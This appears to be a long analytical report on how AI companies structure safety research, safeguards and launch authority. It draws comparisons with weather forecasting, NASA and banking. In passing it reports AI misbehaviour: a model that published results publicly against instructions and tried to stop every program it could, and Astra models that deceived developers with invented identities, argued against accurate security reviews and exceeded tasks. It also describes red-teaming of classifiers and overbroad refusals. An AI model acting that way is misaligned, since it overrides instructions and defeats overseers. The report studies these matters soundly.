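The evidence on xAI is weaker still. Entrepreneur reported that two of its co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other in February 2026, but their departures don't show how the company organizes safety work. The table below leaves out Meta and xAI because the evidence above doesn't establish which safety teams they have or where those teams fit in each company.

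### The documented teams

Classifying these teams takes some judgment, particularly where a company describes a team's purpose but not its daily work. The dates show when the evidence is from, and a team may have changed since then.

| Team | Task | Model | Place in the company | What it publishes | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Risks of models and ways to align future ones | Research | Research teams | Papers and a blog | September 2026 |
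| Anthropic, Interpretability | How models work internally | Research | Research teams | Papers | Undated |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Limits and dangers of models' abilities | Mostly research | Anthropic Institute | A blog | 2026 |
| Anthropic, Safeguards | Usage rules, testing, detection and enforcement | Operations | Its own organization | Test results in system cards | August 2025 |
| Anthropic, Threat Intelligence | Investigation of serious misuse | Operations | Within Safeguards | Regular reports | Undated |
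| Anthropic, Safeguards Research Team | Jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and monitoring | Hybrid | Close to Safeguards | Research | February 2026 |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Labs | Prototypes of new safeguards | Hybrid | Hands its successes to Safeguards teams | Unclear | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | Existential risks from AI | Research, with growing hybrid parts | DeepMind, with links to Gemini and security teams | Papers, plans and a blog | July 2026 |
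| Google, responsibility team | Risks in new models, among other duties | Unclear | DeepMind, with a move to global affairs planned for September | Unclear | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Control of future systems | Research | Dissolved into the research organization | Papers | May 2024 |
| OpenAI, Safety Systems | Safe use of current models | Operations, with some research | Research organization | Test results in system cards | July 2026 |
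| OpenAI, Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from new models | A mixture | Specialists under the head of safety systems | The Preparedness Framework | August 2026 |
| Microsoft, AI Red Team | Attacks on Microsoft's AI products | Operations, with some research | Reports to the product teams that write the fixes | General lessons and a testing tool | October 2024 |

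## How findings become safeguards and failures become research

Microsoft's AI Red Team and Anthropic's Safeguards Labs both pass their results to other teams, and users are no safer until those teams act on them. Researchers, in turn, need to hear about failures in live systems that their own tests missed.

A new safeguard usually goes through five stages. It has to work on a test set, stay within limits on cost and false alarms, and then handle real traffic. After that it needs an owner to maintain it, and eventually someone has to retire it. Anthropic has published enough about its Constitutional Classifiers to show most of these stages.

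### Anthropic's classifiers, from prototype to product

A Constitutional Classifier is a filter trained on examples generated from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with rules listing subjects Claude may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and subjects it may not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful wrote example requests and answers for both kinds of subject. The researchers had the examples translated and paraphrased for variety, then trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check Claude's answers. When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

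Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and in more than 3,000 estimated hours none of them found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. One person seemed to have succeeded, but the classifier had flagged the answer, and a software mistake in its installation had let through up to 128 tokens afterward. A test on stored examples would not have shown this mistake.

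The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have put it into a product. For a later version, which covered chemical weapons, the researchers decided in advance how many false alarms they would accept. For example, the classifiers could raise refusals by at most half a percentage point on one public collection of longer chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within such limits. The researchers also wrote many more rules about harmless subjects and used a smaller, cheaper model.

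Refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic when the new methods were used with rules similar in scope to the prototype's. The chemical-weapons version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. At a million conversations a day, it would mean about 3,800.

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues considered this practical. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which Sharma co-wrote, said that roughly the same figures had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The researchers had probably learned more by then about what it costs to run a classifier on every conversation.

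The 2026 paper compares four systems:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and a classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

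Reading requests and answers together made the defense stronger but cost half as much again. To save money, the researchers had a cheap classifier examine everything and pass only about 10% of traffic to a better one. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run. If running the better one on all traffic costs 1, the two together cost:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first-stage classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so any further large reduction had to come from that stage. The researchers replaced the classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% in compute.

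Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. This comparison favors the new system. The older system in the table, which had different rules and a stricter limit on false alarms than the 2025 version, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop from that system is about a third. The final system refused slightly more often than the one before it, and its main advantages were lower cost and better resistance to attack.

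The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial in which a new system examines real traffic and engineers record what it would have done, without affecting users. Shadow deployments are good for finding false alarms and running costs, but they can't show how many attacks the system missed, so Anthropic still needed red teams.

The paper's list of contributions gives some idea of how much work a hand-over involves. Six people developed the probes and classifiers, and 14 worked on the infrastructure for running them, with two people doing both. Another person supported the monitoring of real traffic. The list doesn't show how many hours anyone worked, but installing the system was clearly more than a small final task. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team works closely with operations staff, so it probably had less trouble finding someone to take responsibility for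 the system than a distant research group would have.

### A stronger model restarts the process

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Users sometimes found this absurd, and one observer quoted in The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The block was this broad because the model could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and the classifier couldn't yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones precisely enough.

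According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Instead, staff rewrote the rules over several weeks after the release, with advice from inside and outside experts, then retrained the classifier. In August the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic still blocks some subjects on purpose, including virology and toxicology, so this figure doesn't measure the drop in mistakes. Anthropic also didn't publish the share of all questions affected, so the result isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier system.

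When a company releases a model with a crude safeguard, harmless users bear the consequences of unfinished research. That seems fair when the alternative might be helping to build a biological weapon, but it works only if users can report the safeguard's mistakes to the company. They can't easily do that if they don't know that a safeguard has changed their answer. Anthropic had hidden another of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted help with developing advanced AI. It told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong tradeoff and that it would make the safeguard visible.

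The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity questions while it improved its classifiers, and accepted that some harmless requests would stay blocked. A company's false-alarm rate on one model therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

A stronger model can also force a company to retire a safeguard. A probe reads the internal numbers of one specific model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 paper. For a new model, the company generally has to train a new probe, test it and set a new threshold. New versions of Claude arrive so often that this work is routine maintenance, and it is unlikely to lead to another research paper.

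### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's researchers found that a simple probe, which scores every token and takes the average, missed 99% of harmful requests in long prompts. This was partly because a short harmful request hardly changes the average. The team's long harmless test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, and 100 harmful tokens in a prompt that long would make up about 0.01% of the text.

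Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms, because any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt can trigger one. One probe of this kind caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 44% of the harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and then uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

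The researchers expressed their error budget by weighting each type of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. These weights make sense when attacks are very rare, but choosing them also means choosing which users to annoy. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Security professionals would notice the difference, so researchers shouldn't make a choice like this alone.

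The Gemini Introspection workstream, a separate group at Google, put the probes into the live product. Kramár and colleagues worked with the group and thanked 15 of its members by name. A hand-over between teams can evidently succeed, at least when both teams are involved before the research is finished.

### From a failure in use to a new test

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model in 2026 shows how problems found in use can become research. The company paused employees' access to the model after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model published them on a public website because the task instructions said to. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

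OpenAI found that when the model improved on tests that staff had built from its failures, it also behaved more safely in use. Staff also found that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so they trained the new model to do better. This training helped address a cause of the failures, and the new monitor limited the damage from any that remained. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can inspect it and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

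Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The replay was a fairly weak test, because the model may not misbehave the same way every time. "Low-severity" also seems generous for one of the misses, in which the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop and failed only because the command timed out.

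In the first several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and kept adjusting the system to interrupt people less often. The company considers the episode evidence for iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and correcting the faults that appear in use.

But OpenAI did not apply the lesson everywhere in time. It wasn't running its monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in that July. After a failure, someone needs to ask where else in the company the same thing could happen, but the researchers who write the new test and the engineers who install the new monitor may not see that as their job.

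### Failures that nobody reports

Employees watching the long-running model knew that something had gone wrong, but ordinary users often don't notice a failure or don't report it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, described how OpenAI looks for these cases. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users who become more upset or frustrated. The search covers only conversations that users' settings allow OpenAI to use for improving its models. The judges then consider whether ChatGPT caused the change, explain what it did wrong and group similar cases.

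In one case, a user waited for hours while ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it couldn't do. In another, ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request for code to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and wrote code that deleted entire rows. A test of either answer by itself might have found nothing wrong, but the users' replies revealed the problem.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. This helps researchers decide where to look, but if such conversations are uncommon, searching only them would miss most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of these break the rules, compared with 1% of the rest. Those 5,000 conversations would contain 100 violations and the other 95,000 would contain 950, so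 searching only the first group would find less than 10% of the total.

The method is also likely to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery. OpenAI would make this worse if it trained its models to keep users cheerful, and Sheahan says that users' mood is only a guide to where to look, not a target for training.

The judges' ratings did reproduce known differences between models, such as GPT-5 making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but having a less conversational tone. More capable judges were also better at finding real problems and rating their severity. Sheahan wants the results to reveal gaps in the Model Spec and in OpenAI's research, and to help staff decide which cases to escalate. This requires someone who reads the groups of cases and has the authority to change a team's plans.

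### What happened in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have had the same problem for much longer. The National Research Council's *From Research to Operations in Weather Satellites and Numerical Weather Prediction* (2000) examined why good American research often failed to improve American forecasts. The National Weather Service did not routinely use satellite data until more than a decade after the first weather satellite went up, and it took another five years to put the data into its computer models. The country had also spent almost $1 billion on a radar network. Forecasters used it for storm warnings, but after nine years its detailed data were still not going into the main forecasting models.

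The research was strong, and the council mostly blamed organization and money. A forecasting service runs day and night, so nobody can switch it off to install something new. The Environmental Modeling Center, which ran the government's forecasting models, lacked the computers to run a new model beside the old one. When a new version had problems, staff sometimes had to return to the old one to keep the forecasts coming. Nobody at the center was clearly responsible for putting research into use. Only 47% of the money for the center's staff came from its regular budget, and the rest was temporary funding from organizations that might have other priorities.

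One new hurricane model took three years to transfer. It greatly improved forecasts of where storms would go, but the National Research Council found that the researchers who had developed it were still doing some of the maintenance because the center had too few programmers. In a case that went better, a doctoral student from the University of Oklahoma developed a new way to predict clouds, then spent two years at the center as a visiting scientist, testing it under working conditions. Forecasts of rain and snow improved significantly.

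The National Research Council recommended a test facility, stable funding for essential staff, better visitor programs and clear responsibility for each transfer. It also wanted researchers and users to plan new instruments together from the start. It reported that agency managers suggested reserving 10% of the cost of a new sensor for getting its data into forecasts.

NOAA, the agency that includes the weather service, tried one of these ideas in the Joint Hurricane Testbed, which it set up with a national research program in 2001. *An Operational Assessment of the Joint Hurricane Testbed's First Decade* (Rappaport, Jiing and colleagues, 2011) covers 50 completed projects. Managers put 35 into operation and turned down 15. Twelve current and former forecasters rated the program as a whole at 2.2 on a scale where 2 meant a significant advance and 3 a transformational one. But the average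 project scored 0.9, slightly less than a minor benefit.

A few successes seem to have made up for many projects that did little. Half of the highest-rated project failed to improve one kind of storm-strength forecast in the time available, but the other half produced wind-probability forecasts that the public could use. The testbed cost $13.46 million over ten years, which is cheap for a program that improves hurricane forecasts. The ratings may be a little too high, since three of the four people who wrote the assessment worked at the forecasting center the testbed served.

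### Which remedies would work at an AI company

An AI company can create something like a test bed through shadow deployment, provided it has computing power to spare. A month-long trial that protects no one is expensive if the classifier adds 24% to costs, but there is little excuse for skipping it if the classifier adds 1%. Forecasters soon find out whether a storm went where they predicted, while an AI company may never learn about an attack that its classifier missed, so its test bed would need planted cases as well as real traffic. The company would also have to repeat the trials because attackers, unlike storms, change their methods in response.

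Joint posts should work well in AI safety too. A researcher who spends a few months with an operations team will learn about long prompts and annoyed customers before designing the next probe, and an engineer who joins a research project early can point out what will be impossible to install. The hurricane program's administration would be a poor model, though, because its funding process took about 15 months per project, and in that time Anthropic might release five or more new versions of Claude.

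A reserved budget is also a good idea, but 10% is probably too little for AI safeguards. A weather sensor is expensive to build, whereas a prototype classifier can be fairly cheap compared with the engineering needed to run it on all of a company's traffic. At both Anthropic and Google, more people seem to have worked on installing the new safeguards than on inventing them. A company should set aside engineers' time for installation before the research ends, because otherwise the project will have to compete for it with the next launch.

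Naming one person to be responsible for each hand-over takes almost no effort, and that person should also be able to cancel it. The hurricane program turned down 30% of its completed projects. An AI company that installs everything its researchers finish is probably not testing the results rigorously enough.

### What separate and merged teams lose

Separate teams lose time and information when work passes between them. Researchers can spend months on a method that fails on live traffic, and operations staff may never ask for a useful method because they don't know it is possible. The National Research Council's *Satellite Observations of the Earth's Environment* (2003) called the gap between research and operations the "valley of lost opportunities". Anthropic's probes grew out of its interpretability research, and a team that only wanted a cheaper classifier might not have thought to look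 there.

A merged team avoids some of these losses but may become less willing to fail. In 2000 the head of NASA encouraged the agency to accept failure in 30% of its space missions for the sake of new technology. NOAA was much more cautious about new sensors because people depended on its forecasts. Both attitudes were sensible, but one team would find it hard to hold both. If the people who built Anthropic's prototype had also been responsible for keeping customers happy, they would have had good reason to abandon a classifier that refused 44% of traffic.

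A merged team may also judge its own work too kindly. The people who built a monitor are poor judges of which of its misses are minor, especially if they are tired of interrupting their colleagues. A company could keep researchers and engineers together and still have someone outside the team review the misses. It could also exempt prototypes from the limits on cost and false alarms until they are ready for real traffic, as long as the researchers know what those limits will be.

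## Reporting lines and the power to stop a launch

An outside reviewer who finds that a monitor missed something serious can't protect anyone unless someone with enough authority acts on the finding. A safety team can have any of four powers over a launch. It may *advise* the people who decide. It may *delay* the launch, for example until it finishes a test. It may *refuse* consent, which stops the launch from going ahead. Its members may *appeal*, taking a disagreement over their manager's head to the chief executive, the board or someone outside the company.

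### Who has which power

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results for a new model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The group can ask for more tests, but the leadership may decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework.

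The advisers' positions also depend on the people they advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who kept recommending against launches might not be reappointed.

Most research groups and operations teams have less formal powers, which follow from the work they do.

| Power | Research group | Operations team |
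|---|---|---|
| Advise | Yes, sometimes in public | Yes, mostly inside the company |
| Delay | Only if a launch depends on its test | Often, for one session, account or experiment |
| Refuse | Almost never | For accounts and sessions, rarely for a launch |
| Appeal | Strong, through papers and outside colleagues | Weaker, through the company's escalation rules |

Managers tend to delegate decisions that are urgent and easy to reverse. OpenAI lets the people who answer its most serious alerts pause an activity because an attack could be over before an executive wakes up, and the company can restart an experiment the next day. Interpretability researchers don't need to give answers within half an hour. Canceling a launch is expensive and less urgent than responding to an attack, so executives usually make that decision themselves.

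Researchers have more power to appeal because people outside the company know and trust them. According to aidatumpoint, Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly noted that GPT-5.6 could show "concerning forms of misaligned behaviors" when it wrote code as an agent. An enforcement analyst whose evidence consists of private conversations can't easily do the same. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October 2026 probably made such appeals feel riskier.

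Delay and refusal can also be hard to tell apart. When a company releases a new version every nine to twelve weeks, a version delayed by ten weeks may never come out.

### Three lines of defense

Banks have a standard way of dividing such powers, called the three lines of defense. The first line is the traders and other staff who take risks in their daily work. The second is a risk department, which sets limits and checks that the traders keep to them. The third is the internal auditors, who examine both and report to the board.

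Jonas Schuett applied this arrangement to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). The research and product teams that build models would be responsible for managing the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists would advise and challenge those teams, and auditors would check whether the whole system worked. Schuett thought this could expose risks that nobody was responsible for and give the board a source of information besides the managers it oversees.

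Safety teams fall in different places in this scheme. An operations team that runs a classifier manages a risk directly, much as a trader does, so someone else should check how well the classifier works. The same is true of researchers who train a model to be honest. Microsoft's AI Red Team is closer to a risk department, because it tests other teams' products and leaves the fixes to them. An evaluator who runs tests before a launch has a similar job, as long as they didn't also train the model.

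Neither research groups nor operations teams supply auditors. Auditors would have to examine both the monitors and the tests, then report to someone who manages neither. METR's investigation at OpenAI came close to this arrangement, although METR is an outside organization.

OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 looks bad by this standard, because it put Mia Glaese in charge of both aligning the models and testing them. A bank regulator would object if the head of trading also ran the risk department. But many large banks had some version of the three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, and it didn't protect them from risks their overseers failed to understand.

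### Closeness and independence

The argument for putting safety staff among the developers, as OpenAI has done, is that they will find problems while there is still time to fix them. It assumes the developers will listen and that the safety staff will keep objecting when their own manager wants to release the model.

The argument for independence is that people are freer to refuse a launch if their budget and promotion don't depend on it. This argument holds only if they hear about the problem in time and know enough to recognize it. An independent team that sees only a polished summary of the results may not realize that it should stop a launch, even if it has the authority to do so.

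Suppose that safety staff who work among the developers notice 90% of serious problems but insist on a delay for only 30% of those. They stop 27% of the problems:

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

If independent staff notice 40% of problems and insist on a delay for 80% of those, they stop 32% of all problems. If they had enough access to notice 60%, they would stop 48%. If the integrated staff were protected enough to insist on a delay 60% of the time, they would stop 54%. Either improvement would stop far more problems than switching structures. These numbers are invented, but they show why changing the reporting line may matter less than fixing the weakness of the existing one.

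### What happened at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers suspected damage while Columbia was still in orbit and tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them.

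In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam strike. It criticized safety staff who attended meetings about the strike without seriously challenging the managers' conclusions. Those staff depended on the shuttle program for funding and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. The program was also under pressure to keep to a schedule for building the International Space Station.

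NASA's safety staff had early access to the discussion, and it made little difference. This is strong evidence that access alone is not enough. NASA's headquarters also had a safety office that was independent of the program, but it didn't help either, because it had no direct authority over the safety staff who worked on the shuttle.

The investigators proposed remedies for both weaknesses. They wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, and its own money to pay for their work. They also recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Its members would have the expertise to judge each exception, and they would be free to refuse one because they would not be responsible for the program's costs or schedule.

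The investigators also noticed that engineers who were worried about the foam had to prove that Columbia was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that AI developers should have to prove safety, as the builders of nuclear reactors do. Regulators would set a limit for each severe risk, and a company would have to show that its risks were below those limits before going ahead. The company's safety team could then stop a launch if it wasn't convinced that they were.

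Wasil and colleagues also cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged Challenger's seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, which Feynman said was "no guarantee that it will not the next time". Foam had also hit shuttles many times before 2003. An AI company could make the same mistake with agents that leave their test environments and happen not to break anything.

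One accident can't establish which structure is best. Investigators look closely at organizations that fail, and no one wrote a comparable report about the flights on which dependent safety staff did their job well. NASA had weeks or months to prepare for each flight of a vehicle it had flown for two decades, while an AI company may have a few weeks to understand a model it has just made. AI safety staff therefore need early information even more than NASA's did.

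### Could an error budget decide?

Stopping a launch takes less courage under Google's error budgets, which set in advance how much a service may fail. A month of 30 days has 43,200 minutes, so a service that has to work 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 of them:

43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2

If an outage uses 30 minutes on the fifth of the month, the developers have 13 left. Once they have used up the budget, they stop releasing new features until the service is back within its target, although they can still make urgent repairs. An engineer doesn't have to persuade anyone that a particular launch is dangerous, because both sides agreed to the limit before they knew whose launch it would stop. In effect, the operations team can refuse launches, and developers have a reason to be careful early in the month.

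This could work well for common, minor failures in AI. For instance, a company could stop changing a classifier once it had wrongly blocked a certain number of harmless requests, or stop expanding an automatic account-banning system when too many appeals succeeded.

It would be absurd for severe harm. A company can't allow itself one AI-assisted epidemic a decade and keep releasing models until it has had one. Even if the permitted rate were extremely low, counting disasters wouldn't show whether the company was meeting it. According to Wasil and colleagues, nuclear reactor designs have to keep the expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. If 100 reactors that just met this standard ran for ten years, the chance of no core damage at all would be about 90%. If they were ten times as dangerous, it would still be 37%:

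(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

A clean record therefore proves little, and regulators have to rely on an analysis of the design before anyone switches the reactor on. For AI-enabled biological weapons, Wasil and colleagues suggest an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000. Under the earlier rule of thumb, supporting a limit that low would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and it isn't clear what would count as a trial.

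A company can count warning signs instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairs of thresholds. When a measure of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test, reaches a certain level, a measure of the company's protections has to reach a matching level. If it can't, development or release should pause. This keeps the best feature of an error budget, which is that people agree on the rule before they know which launch it will affect.

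But a company should be careful about setting an acceptable number of warning signs. If managers permitted four escapes from test environments each quarter, a quarter with three would look like a success. NASA came to accept foam falling from the space shuttle's fuel tank in roughly this way. The sensible limit for this kind of event is zero. Escapes may still happen, but each one should stop the activity until someone understands it.

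### Who slowed OpenAI down?

In August and September 2026, OpenAI delayed one model and refused to release another, so its decisions are a good test of how these powers work in practice.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, which was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had paused some training, held back its largest planned run, and left many experiments waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to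 the computing power used to run the monitored models.

The framework's 2025 rule for a Critical model required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. In practice, OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. Whether that followed the rule depends on whether it had specified suitable standards by then. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable, but on August 18 it still described the update as something it would do.

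OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra six days later. It had some good evidence for going ahead. OpenAI reported that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI itself chose the tests, set the standard and decided that Astra had met it.

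OpenAI hasn't said who decided on the slowdown or who ended it, and its announcements always use "we". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have judged Astra's abilities, and Sam Altman or a delegate would have made the decision. Altman defended the slowdown publicly, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His defense fits the formal rules, but a chief executive would probably explain such a decision no matter who had pushed for it. The on-call engineers, the alignment researchers or the board could have been decisive.

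OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a refusal. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the model's October release, and the company confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. Reports also said the model failed to tell people what it had or hadn't done.

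Jain called this a trade-off. A model should stay within its task, but it shouldn't give up as soon as it meets "friction" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). This sounds like a researcher's view, in which the right balance is still an open question. An operations team would be more likely to ask whether the model was over the limit.

Jain gave the reasons, but that doesn't show whether she had the power to refuse or had advised someone who did. The framework doesn't settle the question either. Its three main categories of risk are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Deception isn't among them, but it matters indirectly, because a company that relies on a dangerous model's good behavior as a safeguard has to show that the model rarely deceives people. OpenAI may have applied that requirement, or its executives may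 have decided that the model wasn't good enough to sell.

Even this refusal was partly a delay. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the failings. The refusal still hurt OpenAI, because the news came a day before its annual developer event and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

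After the changes to the Preparedness team, The Next Web had proposed judging OpenAI's new structure by whether the company would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. The result was mixed. A newspaper reported the pause first, but OpenAI confirmed it within hours and explained its reasons.

The cancellation is good evidence against the strongest criticism of the July merger, that a safety team inside research could no longer stop anything. Two months after the merger, OpenAI cancelled a planned release because of failed safety tests. But outsiders can't see how many times safety staff objected to other launches and lost. A company has much more reason to publicize the launches it stops than the warnings it rejects.

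Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it. Competitors may not be as careful, and a delay at one company is an opportunity for the others. The same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the Astra model already on sale had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The result is hard to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The institute's tests also differed from OpenAI's. But the result is still a good reason for someone other than the developer to test a model before its release as well as after.

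### What companies promise in writing

The companies' own rules mostly don't make clear who can stop a launch, which makes these decisions harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

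Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks the results. Stelling and colleagues included risk culture in this category, along with audits, board oversight and openness with the public.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Risk governance, median company | 20% |
| Risk governance, best practice on every criterion combined | 75% |
| Executive in charge of risk, median company | 0% |
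| Executive in charge of risk, Anthropic | 75% |
| Executive in charge of risk, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 | 25% each |
| Internal audit | 0% at seven of the twelve companies |

The gap of 55 percentage points between the median and the combined best practice was the largest in any category. This is mildly hopeful because, although nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI, an AI company needs no scientific breakthrough to copy the risk officers and auditors that companies in other industries have had for decades. The gap also suggests that AI companies have concentrated on what their tests should measure and written much less about who has to act on the results.

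Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and leave it unclear who has a veto. OpenAI's framework is clearer about the final decision, which belongs to the chief executive. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and a safety team has no agreed limit to enforce without that definition.

The scores rate written frameworks, so a company with excellent habits but a vague framework would do badly. They also depend on the graders' judgment and on a standard that SaferAI's own staff helped write. A company can score well and later weaken its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had the top score in December 2025, softened an earlier promise to pause development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Stelling and colleagues had already found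 that companies had weakened other commitments without a clear explanation.

### What governments ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they govern safety internally. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have to describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

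Those deadlines favor the operations-team model, because a company can't report an incident within 15 days unless someone is watching for incidents and knows whom to tell. SB 53 also strengthens the power to appeal. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires the largest companies to give them an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors.

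A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what would count as a violation. The Next Web put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about 13 minutes of revenue. The bad publicity would probably hurt more. Companies may also respond to the threat of fines by promising less.

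The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers a company's organization in more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance. This division resembles the three lines of defense. Signatories also agree to promote a healthy risk culture and, with some exceptions, to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They have two to 15 days to submit a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm.

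The code leaves room for both ways of organizing safety work. Incident reports need an operations team, while the duty to look for unfamiliar risks and use up-to-date evaluation methods needs people who can do research. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the AI models covered by the code on August 2, 2026, and it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Among these three sets of rules, this comes closest to the outside power to refuse that Jackson wants, although developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

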